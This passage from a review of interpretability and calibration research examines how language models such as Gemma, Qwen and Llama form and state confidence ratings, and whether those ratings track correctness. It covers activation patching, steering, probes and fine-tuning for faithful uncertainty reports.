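Activations at the line break might carry the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence question with those of a low-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both swaps changed the rating more than swaps between questions with similar confidence did.

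The last technique, attention blocking, stops one position in the text from drawing on another. With a shorter prompt and ratings from 0 to 9, the results were:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | About 10%, no more than a control | None |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22–28 |
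| From the line break to the colon | About 21% | 30–36 |

The model therefore seems to gather confidence from the answer at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. Other routes must exist too, since each blockage left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the signal also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers still consider retrieval the main route. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small, although Magistral's reasoning text also carried the signal.

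The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with second-order accounts of human confidence. But these percentages measure how well the activations predict the rating, not how well the rating predicts correctness, so the additional information could be irrelevant to whether the answer is right. In this experiment, token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

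### Components that raise every rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its confidence ratings too high. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took wrong answers that a model had given with high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases confidence dropped sharply, and the researchers traced the components responsible.

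The components with a direct effect were mostly in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Each model has more than 500,000 connections between components. Removing the 3,000 most important reduced its preference for high ratings over low ones by 74–79% on these confident mistakes. The components responded similarly to true and false answers.

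Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence, by the same amount for every question. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
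| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. These figures do not show that the ratings separate right from wrong answers, because a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. The study reports no AUROC, but the Brier scores allow a partial check.

For Llama, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. The answers were the same at both strengths, so by Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the confidence ratings must have lost resolution, which means they were less informative about which answers were right. The Brier score at 0.6 was 0.161, about what a model would get if it were right on 20% of the questions and always stated 20% confidence.

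Qwen's ratings still contained a little information about whether its answers were correct. At a strength of 0.8, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, which is what a model would get if it were right on 17% of the questions and always stated 0% confidence. If Qwen's accuracy was 17%, always stating 17% would have given a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen's best Brier score was 0.130, about 8% lower.

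On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the best Brier scores were 0.242 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Always stating 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25.

The experiments are good evidence that a few components raise these models' ratings. But the increase is about the same for right and wrong answers, so removing it mainly lowers the average rating. That can be done without editing the model's internal computation. Platt scaling, a standard formula for recalibrating scores after the fact, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008.

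### Lowering confidence only where a mistake is likely

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and then answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was confident. It answered "yes" 97.5% of the time. The researchers trained a probe to recognise confident mistakes from the model's activations after the answer. Only when the probe flagged a likely mistake did their program change the strength of certain components in later layers. This could change only the confidence rating, because the answer was already complete.

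This turned 82% of the confident mistakes into "no", along with 11% of the confident correct answers. The AUROC, calculated from the probability of "yes", rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.12. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC rose less, from 0.77 to 0.82.

Since the answers stayed the same, the activations must have contained information about mistakes that was missing from the original ratings. However, researchers trained the probe to recognize mistakes using thousands of similar problems with known answers. The experiment shows that they could extract the information, but not that the model could have used it without their help.

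### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran's study of abstention suggests that stated confidence may partly reflect something other than correctness. Each model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The prompts for the answer and the rating did not mention this choice.

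Kumaran compared how well each confidence signal predicted the later choice and how well it predicted correctness. In all eight combinations of four models and two question sets, stated confidence on a scale of verbal labels predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well, with a median AUROC difference of 0.02. In reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the choice better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

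This kind of gap can arise even when confidence is a good estimate of correctness. Suppose Ruth gives perfectly calibrated ratings of 90% to 60 answers and 40% to another 40, then withdraws every answer she rated 40%. Her ratings predict her withdrawals with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.79, because 6 of the answers she rated 90% are wrong and 16 of those she rated 40% are right.

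Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is only a noisier measure of the same evidence as token probability by removing the part of it that token probability could predict. If it were, the remainder would predict nothing. Instead, the remainder still predicted the model's choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran removed from token probability the part that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the model's choice (0.63).

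Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer than as a noisy estimate of correctness. It could also be an estimate of correctness based partly on misleading cues. A person who trusts whatever sounds familiar will give high ratings to familiar answers and also be willing to act on them. The ratings will predict the person's decisions better than they predict which answers are correct, but they are still the person's estimates of correctness. The experiment does not distinguish between these interpretations. Under either one, a user who sees "90%" learns more about whether the model will commit to its answer than about whether the answer is right.

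The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same difference. Just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would commit, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also extracted a steering pattern from stated confidence and removed its overlap with token probability. Steering with what remained changed how often the model abstained.

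The figure of 0.66 also suggests that the model had limited hidden information to report. A formula that combined its ratings and token probabilities did about as well. Qwen3-4B's activations apparently contained much more information about its mistakes in mathematics. One plausible reason is that a faulty calculation leaves traces in the activations, whereas a model that never learned an obscure fact may process a wrong answer much like a right one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for instance, probes could detect that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step, but its stated confidence mainly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. Whether a model lacks information about its errors or fails to report it may therefore depend on the type of question.

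### Faithful reports of a wrong estimate

One remedy is to train a model to report its internal estimate faithfully. Researchers usually measure that estimate by the agreement among repeated answers. A report is faithful if it matches this agreement, and calibrated if it matches accuracy. The two are connected:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − internal estimate) + (internal estimate − accuracy)

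Faithful reporting removes only the first difference on the right. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten on each of 100 questions, perhaps because it has learned some common misconceptions, and its usual answer is right on 60 of them. If it faithfully states 90% confidence in those answers, it is overconfident by 30 points. To be calibrated, it would have to state 60%, but then it would not be faithfully reporting how often it gives the same answer.

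In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly for faithfulness, with smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration. Each model also had to predict how faithful its own ratings were. Among its more faithful responses, those with more accurate predictions counted for more in training. The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten question sets, including mathematics and science.

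The table shows the average results for two models with 8 billion parameters. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect. The Brier score measures how well a model's internal estimate, rather than its stated one, matches whether the answer is correct.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 | Without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
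| Llama 3.1 | With self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 | Without self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 | With self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Faithfulness carried over well to new kinds of questions. For comparison, the three leading models tested, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.61 and 0.70, even with prompts designed to help.

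Llama's results show that faithful reports of confidence can still be inaccurate. The most faithful version had a worse internal estimate than the version trained without self-prediction. Its Brier score of 0.26 was slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy of 41%. Someone who reads its ratings as chances of being right would often be misled. The internal estimate also changed during training, perhaps because a model can become more faithful either by changing its reports or by changing how consistently it answers.

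### How far better reporting carries over

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried to correct both differences at once. They asked each training question several times, measured how much the answers agreed, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. They then fine-tuned models to state this accuracy as their confidence. In the earlier example, the training target would be 60% rather than 90%.

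GPT-4.1 mini's confidence estimates improved greatly on new questions of the kind used in training. For school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers cannot explain the gain.

The researchers also trained the model on a related task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The next table shows its confidence ratings on three unfamiliar subjects after training on ratings alone and after training on both tasks.

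| Subject | Measure | Before | Ratings only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Law | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Common misconceptions | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

AUROC rose on all three subjects, though by less than on school mathematics. Calibration improved in medicine and law. ECE increased on misconceptions, but the increase was not statistically reliable. An agreement level that corresponds to 60% accuracy on one kind of question may correspond to a different accuracy on another, so some loss of calibration on new subjects is to be expected.

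A model that had learned to rate single answers was not consistently better at comparing two questions, and training on comparisons did not improve its ratings. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines instead of drawing on one shared estimate. Alternatively, the model may have a shared estimate but need to learn separately how to express it in each task.

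Training GPT-4.1 mini on ratings and comparisons together improved both. The same training improved Llama 3.1 70B's ratings on new subjects, but its comparisons were no better than after training on comparisons alone. Smaller models may be harder to train this way. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a preregistered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to report the agreement among its own answers as its confidence failed, and the training worked only with a change made after that failure.
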